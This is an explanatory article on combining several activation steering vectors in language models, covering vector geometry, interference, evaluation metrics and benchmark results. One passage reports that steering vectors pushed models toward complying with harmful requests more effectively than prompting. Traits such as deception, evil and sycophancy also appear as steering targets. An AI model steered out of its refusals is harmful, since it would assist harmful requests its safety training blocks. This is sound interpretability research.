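# Combining several steering vectors in one model, and how they interfere

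## Steering vectors and what it means to combine them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to make some property of that text stronger or weaker. The property, or attribute, can be the reply's language, length or tone, a personality trait, or how readily the model refuses requests. Steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the operator can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next.

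Composition means applying two or more steering vectors in the same forward pass, the single run through the network that yields the next piece of text. This is appealing because ten vectors, each made separately, would cover 1,013 different combinations of two or more attributes, provided that each vector still works when added to the others. Other methods train a component for a particular set of attributes, but Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORBIT* that swapping or adding even one attribute then takes new labelled data and more training. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, call the evidence on plain addition mixed, with some groups reporting that the vectors damage one another and others reporting mild success.

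### The residual stream

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the usual architecture for such models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Steering usually acts on the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

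*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is a vector that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

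Layers already pass information to one another by addition, so adding a vector from outside is a natural way to intervene. The layers above the injection point then process the shifted state, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, and the model predicts the next token from the result.

### From examples to a vector

The usual recipe is a subtraction. One runs the model on examples that have the attribute and on examples that lack it, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and takes the difference of the two averages:

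v = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

This is the mean-difference vector. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter. Because both prompts contain the same question, its contribution largely cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many varied pairs reduces the remaining noise.

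The formula has barely changed since. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls it the most widely used method, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (November 2026) still defines its vectors this way. Researchers differ on details such as which token to record. Kang and colleagues use the last token of the prompt.

To steer, one multiplies the vector by a number, the coefficient a, and adds it to the stream at the chosen layer:

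h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream before the intervention and h' is the stream after it. A positive coefficient strengthens the attribute and a negative one weakens it. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and a coefficient of 2, Llama 2 7B's reply praised the idea. With a coefficient of −2, the reply declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. Larger coefficients degraded the text, which limits how strongly one can steer. Several vectors added together presumably share that limit.

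A mean-difference vector is also only an estimate. If the friendly examples in a dataset happen to be longer than the unfriendly ones, the "friendliness" vector will partly encode length. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) warn of this contamination and measure how much the quality of the estimate matters. Across six models and 38 datasets, they divided the squared distance between the two group means by the scatter within the groups. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered. In synthetic data, where they had planted the true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the recovered vector matched that direction. These results are only correlations, and the tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions. Still, they suggest that some vectors are poor before anyone combines them, so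 a pair may fail because one of its vectors was already poor.

### Length and angle

A two-dimensional example can show the two quantities that describe how a pair of vectors relate. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and extraction produced a warmth vector w = (3, 4) and a sycophancy vector s = (5, 0).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and s also has length 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has the same direction and length 1. The unit vector of w is (0.6, 0.8).

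The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: w·s = 3×5 + 4×0 = 15. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 15/(5×5) = 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ("orthogonal") vectors, such as w and (4, −3), and −1 for opposite vectors, with other angles falling in between. Adding w moves the activation 5 units in the warmth direction and, because the cosine is 0.6, also moves it 0.6×5 = 3 units in the sycophancy direction.

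The effect of a coefficient depends on the length of the steering vector it multiplies. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the default convention, in which a coefficient of 1 shifts the activation by the full distance between the two group means. Kang and colleagues instead rescale every vector to a unit vector u and add a·u, so the coefficient a alone sets the size of the shift. They needed coefficients of 1 to 8 for Llama models and 10 to 80 for Qwen models, because the raw vectors from the two families differ greatly in length. A coefficient therefore means little unless its convention is also reported, and coefficients from different models may not be comparable.

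### Why addition might work, and what crowds it

The main reason to expect steering vectors to combine is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) writes this, in simplified notation, as h = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …, where each d is the direction for one feature of the text, such as being about dogs, and each z is the amount of that feature present. If the equation held exactly and each steering vector matched a different feature's direction, adding a vector would increase the amount of that feature and leave the others unchanged. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes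 a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong form include the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute because it allows any number of exceptions, and much work on steering assumes it. The survey adds that the best-known theoretical derivations apply only to a model's last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers. The hypothesis therefore gives good reason to try adding vectors, but little assurance that any particular pair will combine as expected.

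The other difficulty is limited space. A stream with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language involves far more concepts than that. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but some of the directions must then overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller case, with three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is present, the other two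 give negative readings, and discarding those recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present in equal amounts, the vectors add up to zero and none can be recovered. This kind of storage works because features are rarely present together. Combining steering vectors makes that less true, since it pushes several features up at once, often at every token of the reply.

Crowding alone, however, requires little overlap. Shi and colleagues cite a classical bound showing that among d unit vectors in m dimensions, where d is larger than m, at least one pair must have a cosine with absolute value of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016. Measured overlaps can be far larger. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between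 those for concise and expert. Overlaps this large probably come from what the concepts mean, or from the examples used to extract the vectors, rather than from crowding. Even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts.

### The general formula

For K steering vectors v₁ to v_K with coefficients a₁ to a_K, all injected at one layer, composition is a weighted sum:

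h' = h + a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + … + a_K·v_K = h + Σ a_k·v_k

The vectors may be raw mean differences or unit vectors. The alternative is to give each vector its own layer. Writing l_k for the layer chosen for vector k, the intervention there is

h'(l_k) = h(l_k) + a_k·v_k, for each k from 1 to K

with each v_k extracted at the layer where it goes in. Because additions to the stream persist, the two versions would leave the same total behind if the layers in between ignored the first vector. Those layers do respond to it. By the time the second vector enters, the stream holds the first one plus everything the intervening layers have computed from it.

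Kang and colleagues used the version with separate layers to steer Llama-3.1-8B toward short replies in German. One prompt was a question about how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. The steered reply was "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen", roughly "Vaccine protects against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain". The researchers list this reply among their successes. It is short and in German, but it contains two grammatical errors and doesn't mention herd immunity.

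### An assistant that is warm without flattering

Ogasawara and colleagues give psychotherapy as a case where the combination matters, because a language model used for it should be warm towards patients without telling them whatever they want to hear. Their example is a patient who feels low and wants to cheer up with ice cream. The unsteered model allowed some ice cream and warned against overdoing it. With sycophancy raised and warmth lowered, it agreed without any warning and offered little comfort. With both raised, its reply was encouraging but still agreed with the patient. With warmth raised and sycophancy lowered, its reply was understanding, weighed the drawbacks and suggested healthier alternatives.

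In the formula, that last setting is h' = h + a₁·w − a₂·s. With the two-dimensional vectors from above and both coefficients at 1, the total shift is (3, 4) − (5, 0) = (−2, 4). Its component in the warmth direction is −2×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 2. The warmth vector alone would move the activation 5 units in that direction, so subtracting the sycophancy vector removes three fifths of the push towards warmth. This is an example of interference, in which applying one vector changes another vector's effect on its own attribute.

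Interference can come from the vectors' geometry, from the layers after the injection, or from the behaviours themselves. Geometric interference depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so it can be detected before the model generates any text. Two vectors may partly cancel, as above, or one may be so much longer than the rest that it determines the direction of the sum.

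Steering vectors can interfere even when their directions barely overlap, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit in a later layer stays at zero until its input passes 1. If each of two vectors raises that input from 0 to 0.8, neither has any effect on the unit alone, but together they raise the input to 1.6 and the unit switches on. Interference also depends on which directions the later layers read. Garg and colleagues show that two features with overlapping directions can still be perfectly separable, as long as the direction for reading each one is orthogonal to the direction that stores the other. The cosine between two steering vectors is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is not enough to determine whether they will interfere.

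Some behaviours are hard to combine by any method. The University of Oxford (2026) reported that chatbots trained to be warmer, without steering vectors, made more mistakes and became more sycophantic. Lujain Ibrahim, a doctoral student who worked on the study, said that people also find it difficult to be very friendly while telling someone a hard truth. A good therapist can do both, but other pairs of attributes are harder to reconcile. Making two vectors orthogonal removes the overlap between them, but it will not produce a reply that is both exhaustive and one sentence long.

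## Measuring control of several attributes at once

The average of several attribute scores can rise while one of the attributes gets worse. In an example from Ghasemi and colleagues, a small Llama model answered a question about sustainable living while they steered it to sound casual, cautious and empathetic. GPT-4o-Mini, the language model they used as a judge, rated each tone from 0 to 10. Adding the three vectors raised the average from 4.33 to 5.33. Casualness rose from 3 to 7 and empathy from 4 to 5, but caution fell from 6 to 4.

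### Scores that depend on the weakest attribute

One remedy is the harmonic mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ it is

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 2/(1.11 + 10) = 0.18. If any score is zero, the harmonic mean is zero. Kang and colleagues use the harmonic mean, as does *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). Both groups include the reply's relevance to the question among the scores, so that meaningless German doesn't count as successful steering towards German.

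For short replies in German, Kang and colleagues combine three numbers into H: the share of replies that a language classifier recognises as German with over 95% confidence, the fraction by which the replies are shortened, and the relevance rating. If every reply is relevant, in German and half its former length, the numbers are 1, 1 and 0.5, and H is 0.75. They average each number over all replies before combining them. Suppose all replies are relevant, but half are in German at full length and the other half are in English and 90% shorter. H is still 0.57, although no reply is both short and in German.

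An attribute that the model already showed before steering also raises the harmonic mean. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore measure the change in each attribute, Δ, which is its steered rating minus its unsteered rating. Their fraction improved is the share of targeted attributes with a positive Δ, averaged over replies. It is two thirds for the sustainable-living reply. A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one, and a result of 50% for pairs is ambiguous, because half the replies may have improved on both attributes or every reply on only one. Plain addition scored between 47% and 56% on pairs of tones across three models, which is the range where this ambiguity is greatest. The published figures also conflict. For pairs of personality traits on the small Llama model, the group's own method, ORBIT, which rotates activations, scores 57% in the article's text and 81% in its table. Plain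 addition scores 32% in the text and 42% in the table. ORBIT leads in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The same group's geometric gain takes the size of each change into account:

G = ±(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The sign is positive if every attribute improved and negative otherwise. Gains of 4 and 0.2 average 2.1, but their geometric gain is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The sustainable-living reply, with changes of +4, +1 and −2, has a positive average of +1 but a geometric gain of −2, because one attribute got worse.

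Negative values are much harder to interpret. Changes of +9 and −1 give −3, while changes of −1 and −1 give −1, so harming both attributes ranks higher than greatly improving one and slightly harming the other. Once any attribute fails to improve, larger gains elsewhere make the score worse. This also affects real replies, such as ORBIT's reply to the sustainable-living question, which left caution at 6 and raised each of the other tones by 4 points. The full formula adds a small constant to each |Δ| so that zeros don't break the calculation. If that constant were 0.001, ORBIT's reply would score −0.25, which is worse than the −0.001 for a reply with no changes at all.

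Averaging the geometric gain over many replies can also hide declines in individual attributes. For sets of three tones on the small Llama model, ORBIT's average gain was +0.02, but its weakest attribute fell by 0.99 points on average. ORBIT's positive averages therefore do not confirm that all targeted attributes improve together, although Ghasemi and colleagues interpret them that way. The 0.99-point fall is the minimum improvement, the smallest Δ in the set, which they also report. It is easier to interpret than the geometric gain, and giving every attribute's change separately is clearer still.

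### Three test sets

Testing combinations requires questions that a model can sensibly answer in several styles. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced two sets of such questions in *Beyond Linear Steering*, along with K-Steering, a method that steers with a trained classifier. They argue that earlier datasets mostly grouped yes-or-no attributes that do not combine naturally in one reply. They had GPT-4o-Mini write the new questions and instructed it to keep them neutral in style.

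ToneBank has 1,184 questions in 18 categories, including nutrition, parenting and personal finance. Its five tones are expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. DebateMix has 978 questions on contested subjects and ten debating styles: reductio ad absurdum, appeal to precedent, straw man, shifting the burden of proof, analogy, concession and pivot, empirical grounding, moral framing, refutation by distinction, and answering objections in advance. There are ten possible pairs of tones and 45 possible pairs of styles.

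Ghasemi and colleagues added TraitFactory, which covers personality instead of style. It has 1,077 questions in 20 categories and 13 traits, of which their main experiments use only deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

Gains on different sets are not directly comparable. Before steering, the small Llama model averaged 3.80 out of 10 on single ToneBank tones and 1.43 on single TraitFactory traits, so the traits had more room to rise. Some ToneBank pairs also conflict by definition. Oozeer and colleagues describe the expert tone as formal and the casual tone as informal, so a low joint score for that pair may be a poor measure of the steering method.

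### Choosing how hard to steer

Any method can look weak if its coefficient is too small, or destructive if it is too large. Oozeer and colleagues therefore use coherence calibration, which searches for the largest coefficient that still leaves the text coherent. They start with a range, typically 0.1 to 1,024, and test a value in the middle. The steered model writes 20 replies, and GPT-4o-Mini rates each one's coherence from 0 to 100. If more than one reply falls below a threshold, set between 30 and 60, the search moves to the lower half of the range. Otherwise it moves to the upper half. After 12 rounds they keep the largest value that passed. Ghasemi and colleagues run eight rounds between 1 and 32 with a threshold of 50, which narrows the range to a width of about 0.12.

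For plain addition, Oozeer and colleagues average the vectors and then search for one coefficient for the whole combination. This adjusts the overall steering strength but not the balance between attributes. The choice of threshold could also change which method appears best. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to be humorous and sycophantic, doubling the calibrated coefficient for plain addition gave that method its highest attribute score but reduced coherence from 92 to 73. Comparing methods over a range of coefficients is therefore more informative.

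Coherence calibration also assumes that a stronger push yields more of the attribute until the text breaks down. Ogasawara and colleagues found a vector for which this is false. Its power-seeking score peaked at about half the default coefficient and then declined. They instead look for the range of coefficients over which the attribute score rises steadily, and rescale that range to run from −1 to 1. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, keep the coherence limit but don't use a judge. They reject a coefficient if any sampled reply is too repetitive, or if its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the unsteered model finds the text, rises by more than 20%.

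Kang and colleagues choose each vector's coefficient by testing that vector alone, then reuse it in combinations, as Gurgurov and colleagues do for plain addition. Two vectors that are harmless separately may then be too strong together. Calibrating the coefficients together avoids this, but each vector may then be applied more weakly than it was alone.

### Controls

A low score for a combination could come from interference, from steering too strongly, or from a vector that doesn't work even on its own. A high score might be no better than simply asking the model would achieve. Six controls help separate these explanations, but the four main studies of composition ran only some of them.

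| Control | Oozeer and colleagues | Ghasemi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random vectors of equal length | No | No | No | No |
| One vector at the combined length | No | No | No | No |
| Prompting baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge test | Yes | For ORBIT only | No | Yes |
| Second judge | 15 selected cases | One model and test set | No | Yes |

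**Each vector alone.** Ogasawara and colleagues' results for warmth and sycophancy show why each vector must also be tested alone. The unsteered model scored 61.5% on warmth. Adding the warmth vector raised this to 66.0%, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 26.5%, and doing both gave 30.0%. The warmth vector therefore added 3.5 points in the combination, compared with 4.5 alone. Nearly all of the loss was a cross-effect, meaning a change in one behaviour caused by steering another. Without the single-vector results, the low combined score could be mistaken for a failure of the warmth vector. This comparison works only if the coefficients stay the same. Oozeer and colleagues recalibrate them for every combination, as do Ghasemi and colleagues, so an attribute can score lower in a pair simply because its vector was applied less strongly. The scores must also have room to change,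 since a probability near its maximum can barely rise.

**Random vectors and combined length.** A large enough push in any direction could disrupt a model and might shorten its replies, which would count as conciseness. This can be checked with random vectors of the same length. Ong and colleagues ran a small version of this test with single vectors. Random directions changed the judge's scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the calibrated coefficient, while the median significant side effect of a real steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25. Direction therefore seems to matter far more than length alone, at least for single vectors.

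A related control is to steer with a single vector scaled to the length of the sum. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 5 have a sum of length 7.1. If one of them, scaled to 7.1, damages the text as much as the pair does, then the length of the combined vector is the likely cause. Without this control, the four studies cannot fully separate harm caused by combining attributes from harm caused by steering more strongly.

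Prompting a model for the attributes takes less work than steering and often works better. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, Gurgurov and colleagues report an average harmonic mean of 72.4 for prompting, 49.6 for adding constant vectors, and 82.5 for their jointly trained method. Kang and colleagues found that steering generally did worse than prompting when combining language with conciseness. Steering did better when combining language with compliance with harmful requests, but the prompt in that case only asked the model not to refuse, an instruction that safety-trained models often ignore.

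The ToneBank results lack a prompting baseline, which is a serious gap. Both groups that used ToneBank made their vectors by first prompting the model to adopt each tone, so the model could already produce these tones on request. The results do not show whether steering produces them any better.

**Knowledge.** Steering can give a reply the right tone while making the model less capable. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, Gurgurov and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. Guessing would score roughly 31%, so the combinations removed most of the accuracy above chance. Oozeer and colleagues found much smaller losses for averaged vectors: Llama-3.2-3B fell from 57.3% to between 52.8% and 55.5%, on a test of only 171 questions. The difference is probably due in part to where the vectors were added,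 since Gurgurov and colleagues steer at every layer and Oozeer and colleagues at just one.

Ghasemi and colleagues rescored one model's TraitFactory replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its attribute ratings had a correlation of 0.775 with GPT-4o-Mini's, and both judges ranked the methods in the same order for pairs and triples. Oozeer and colleagues mainly use a classifier applied to the model's final-layer activations. They checked it against GPT-4o-Mini on the combinations where the classifier showed the largest differences between K-Steering and averaged vectors. The classifier and GPT-4o-Mini agreed on the better method in 10 of 15 cases, but in only 2 of the 5 cases with three attributes.

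Scores also depend on whether the rating request covers one attribute or several. In the examples that Ghasemi and colleagues print, GPT-4o-Mini gives the same unsteered reply about sustainable living 3 for caution when it rates caution alone, and 6 when it rates three tones together. The small Llama model's unsteered average on ToneBank likewise rises from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triples, although each tone appears equally often in all three groups. Ratings of one attribute are therefore not comparable with ratings of three, even without steering.

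Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In Ong and colleagues' study, the scores of two judge models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers then rated 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's drafts, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores met the preset standard, a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the researcher's ratings, on only four behaviours.

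## What happens when vectors are summed: overlap, length and cancellation

Steering vectors added at the same layer sum to a single vector, so later layers receive one shift. How much of that shift goes towards each attribute depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them.

### Overlap between two vectors

Take two unit vectors u and w whose cosine similarity is c, so that u·w = c, and add them with coefficients a and b. The total shift is s = a·u + b·w. Its component in the direction of u is

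s·u = a(u·u) + b(w·u) = a + b·c

By the same steps, its component in the direction of w is b + a·c. The length of the whole shift is √(a² + b² + 2abc).

If c is zero, each attribute receives exactly its own coefficient. If c is negative, the vectors partly cancel each other. If c is positive, each vector adds to the other's effect, and both attributes get more than the operator asked for.

The tone vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues measured at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B include both opposing and overlapping pairs. Concise and expert have a cosine of −0.45, so adding them with coefficients of 1 gives each tone a push of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Casual and empathetic have a cosine of 0.46, so the same coefficients give each of them a push of 1.46, which is 2.7 times as strong.

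Larger coefficients can make up for cancellation, but they lengthen the total shift. To give each attribute a push of 1, both coefficients must equal 1/(1 + c), and the total shift then has length √(2/(1 + c)). Concise and expert need coefficients of 1.82 and a total shift of length 1.91, while casual and empathetic need coefficients of 0.68 and a total shift of length 1.17. As c approaches −1, the required length grows without limit.

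These angles hold only for the layer where they were measured. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same two tones can be nearly orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another. Concepts with opposite meanings also don't necessarily have exactly opposite vectors. Their vectors for honesty and dishonesty have a cosine of about −0.52, averaged over the model's depth. Two unit vectors at that angle add up to a vector of length 0.98, so steering towards honesty and dishonesty at once would still push the model about as far as either vector alone. The combined vector presumably reflects the particular prompts used to make each vector more than honesty itself.

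It is harder to show that cancellation weakens the attributes in the text. Ghasemi and colleagues combined the concise and expert tones by rotating the activation towards each one separately and adding the two changes. Conciseness rose only from 5.75 to 6.06 out of 10, and expertise from 7.50 to 7.63. Cancellation could explain these small gains, but expertise also had little room to rise, and the same procedure did no better with empathy and sycophancy, whose vectors are less opposed. Empathy rose by 0.13 and sycophancy fell by 0.06.

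### When one vector is much longer

Raw mean-difference vectors differ in length as well as direction. Among the TraitFactory traits on the same small Llama model, the longest vector at layer 7 had 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio was only 1.4 at layer 14, and it rose slightly to 1.6 by layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. These ratios are far smaller than the orders-of-magnitude differences that Ghasemi and colleagues warn about.

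Suppose that the longest and shortest vectors at layer 7, whose lengths have a ratio of 2.8, were orthogonal. Their sum would be √(2.8² + 1²) = 2.97 times as long as the shorter vector. Its cosine would be 2.8/2.97 = 0.94 with the longer vector and 1/2.97 = 0.34 with the shorter, so it would point mostly in the longer vector's direction, an effect called norm dominance. At a ratio of 1.4, the cosines would be more balanced, at 0.81 and 0.58.

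When two steering vectors are orthogonal, the shorter one still contributes its full push to the sum, but norm dominance can become a problem when something limits the total. If the operator scales the sum down to keep the text coherent, the smaller push may become too weak to have a visible effect. Later layers also rescale the residual stream before processing it, so a long push in one direction can reduce the effect of a short one in another.

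When two vectors have a negative cosine, the longer one can reverse the effect of the shorter one. If their lengths are 1 and 2.8 and their cosine is −0.45, the net push in the shorter vector's direction is 1 − 0.45×2.8 = −0.26. Adding both vectors would then steer the model away from one of the intended attributes. At this angle, the reversal begins once the length ratio passes 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The ratio of 2.8 and the cosine of −0.45 come from different test sets and layers, so this calculation shows what could happen, and Ghasemi and colleagues did not observe it.

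### What unit normalisation fixes

Dividing each vector by its length removes norm dominance as long as the coefficients are equal. It doesn't change the angles between vectors, so the push on each attribute is still a + b·c. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that the coefficients therefore remain entangled. Changing one alters the push on every attribute whose vector overlaps with that coefficient's vector, and five attributes have ten pairs of vectors that could overlap. The operator therefore cannot simply tune the coefficients one at a time.

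Steering vectors of equal length can also have unequal effects. Ogasawara and colleagues found that each vector has its own most steerable interval, and Kang and colleagues, who normalise their vectors, still choose a separate coefficient for each attribute and model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, one at a time. As the coefficient increased, the behaviour typically strengthened, peaked at a low to moderate value and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Personality traits peaked at smaller coefficients than personas such as a pirate, and a few formatting habits kept improving with stronger steering. If all vectors are given the same length, some could therefore be too weak while others are past their peak.

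Normalisation would be a mistake if a vector's raw length indicated how well it steers. Bas and Novak found no sign that it does, since the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the behaviour appeared. This result is hard to interpret because they describe the separation as a difference in activations in one passage and as a difference in trait scores in another. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that a ratio that also accounts for scatter predicted steering well, so length alone is probably a poor guide.

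### Sums, averages and the number of vectors

When vectors are orthogonal, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths. Adding n orthogonal vectors of length L therefore gives a vector of length L√n, which still pushes each attribute by L. Averaging them divides both by n, so the result has length L/√n and pushes each attribute by only L/n. A compromise is to rescale the sum to length L, which pushes each attribute by L/√n.

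| Orthogonal unit vectors | Sum: push per attribute | Sum: total length | Average: push per attribute | Average: total length | Sum rescaled to length 1: push per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Total length matters because a large enough shift disrupts the text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the disturbance relative to the activation's own length:

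ρ = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

The bars denote length. In steering from English to Chinese, many of the settings that worked had a fairly small ρ, and larger values were more often accompanied by unstable or degenerate text. For n orthogonal unit vectors with the same coefficient a, ρ equals a√n/‖h‖. Adding vectors while keeping a constant therefore increases the disturbance, and keeping the disturbance constant requires a smaller a, which weakens the push on each attribute. Rescaling the sum cannot avoid this trade-off, which may partly explain why van der Weij and colleagues' combined vectors largely failed.

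Ghasemi and colleagues' results for plain addition allow a rough check, because they tuned the coefficient for each combination to keep the text coherent. If the text always broke down at the same total vector length, and effects were proportional to the length of each vector added, each orthogonal vector would keep 71% of its separate effect in a pair and 58% in a triple. The judge's scores, out of 10, rose on average by the following amounts.

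| Model and attributes | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Pairs of traits on the two Llama models kept 59% and 72% of the single-trait rise, which is close to what the √n rule predicts. The rule underestimates the other losses in the table. Pairs of tones kept only about a third, and on Qwen the effect on pairs of traits almost disappeared. Overlap between the tone vectors may explain some of the extra loss. The judge also gives unsteered replies higher scores when it rates several tones together, which leaves less room for improvement and may explain some of the loss too.

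Averaging works much better when the vectors point in similar directions. If every pair among n unit vectors has cosine c, adding their average moves the activation by (1 + (n − 1)c)/n along each attribute's direction. For nine vectors with a cosine of 0.5, this is 0.56, compared with 0.11 for nine orthogonal ones.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, averaged nine vectors that each reduce one social bias, such as bias about age, race or religion, and tested the result on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Mistral 7B answered 53.6% of the questions correctly without steering, 65.5% on average with the individual vectors and 69.3% with their average. The gains over the individual vectors were smaller on Llama (80.1% to 81.6%) and Qwen (86.1% to 86.9%). The averaged vector beat the vector tuned for the bias being tested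 in 19 of 27 comparisons. But all nine vectors serve one broad goal, and averaging strengthens what they share while diluting the rest. If an operator wants replies that are both brief and in German, averaging a brevity vector with a German vector would dilute the parts that produce each trait.

### Every pair of 19 traits

Combination studies usually test only a few attributes, so it is hard to tell how common failure is. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits on Qwen3-8B. The traits include sarcasm, anger, optimism and the "Big Five" personality dimensions. For each pair, they added both mean-difference vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they had used for single traits. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, rated each trait from 0 to 100.

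They compared each trait's score in the pair with the highest score it had reached alone, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **Constructive:** both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scores at least 50, while the other falls by more than 20.
- **Destructive:** both traits fall by more than 20.

As written, these definitions overlap and leave gaps. If both traits fell from 90 to 65, the pair would count as dominant and also as destructive, although each trait would still be fairly strong. If neither trait fell much but one scored 45, the pair would fit no category. Still, pairs labelled destructive do seem to be real failures, since their two scores added up to 56 out of 200 on average, compared with 106 for constructive pairs.

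Zeng and colleagues found 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs. The outcome depended heavily on whether the model already showed the traits. They counted a trait as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. Three traits qualified, while the other 16 scored below 70 and gained at least 10 points.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
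|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one non-default | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two non-defaults | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors, but at least part of the pattern could arise because the model shows these traits without steering. A default trait can therefore score highly even when its vector does nothing, and a pair containing one can be destructive only if steering suppresses something the model normally does. All 51 pairs with a default trait also take it from the same three traits, one of which, loquacity, might appear even in rambling or damaged text.

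The vectors in destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones, so cancellation doesn't explain why the destructive pairs failed. These pairs included anger with evil and evil with sarcasm, which are not opposites. Kang and colleagues report a similar result for language and conciseness. Combining the two became less reliable at later layers, where the cosine between their vectors was higher.

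### Whether the combined push was too strong

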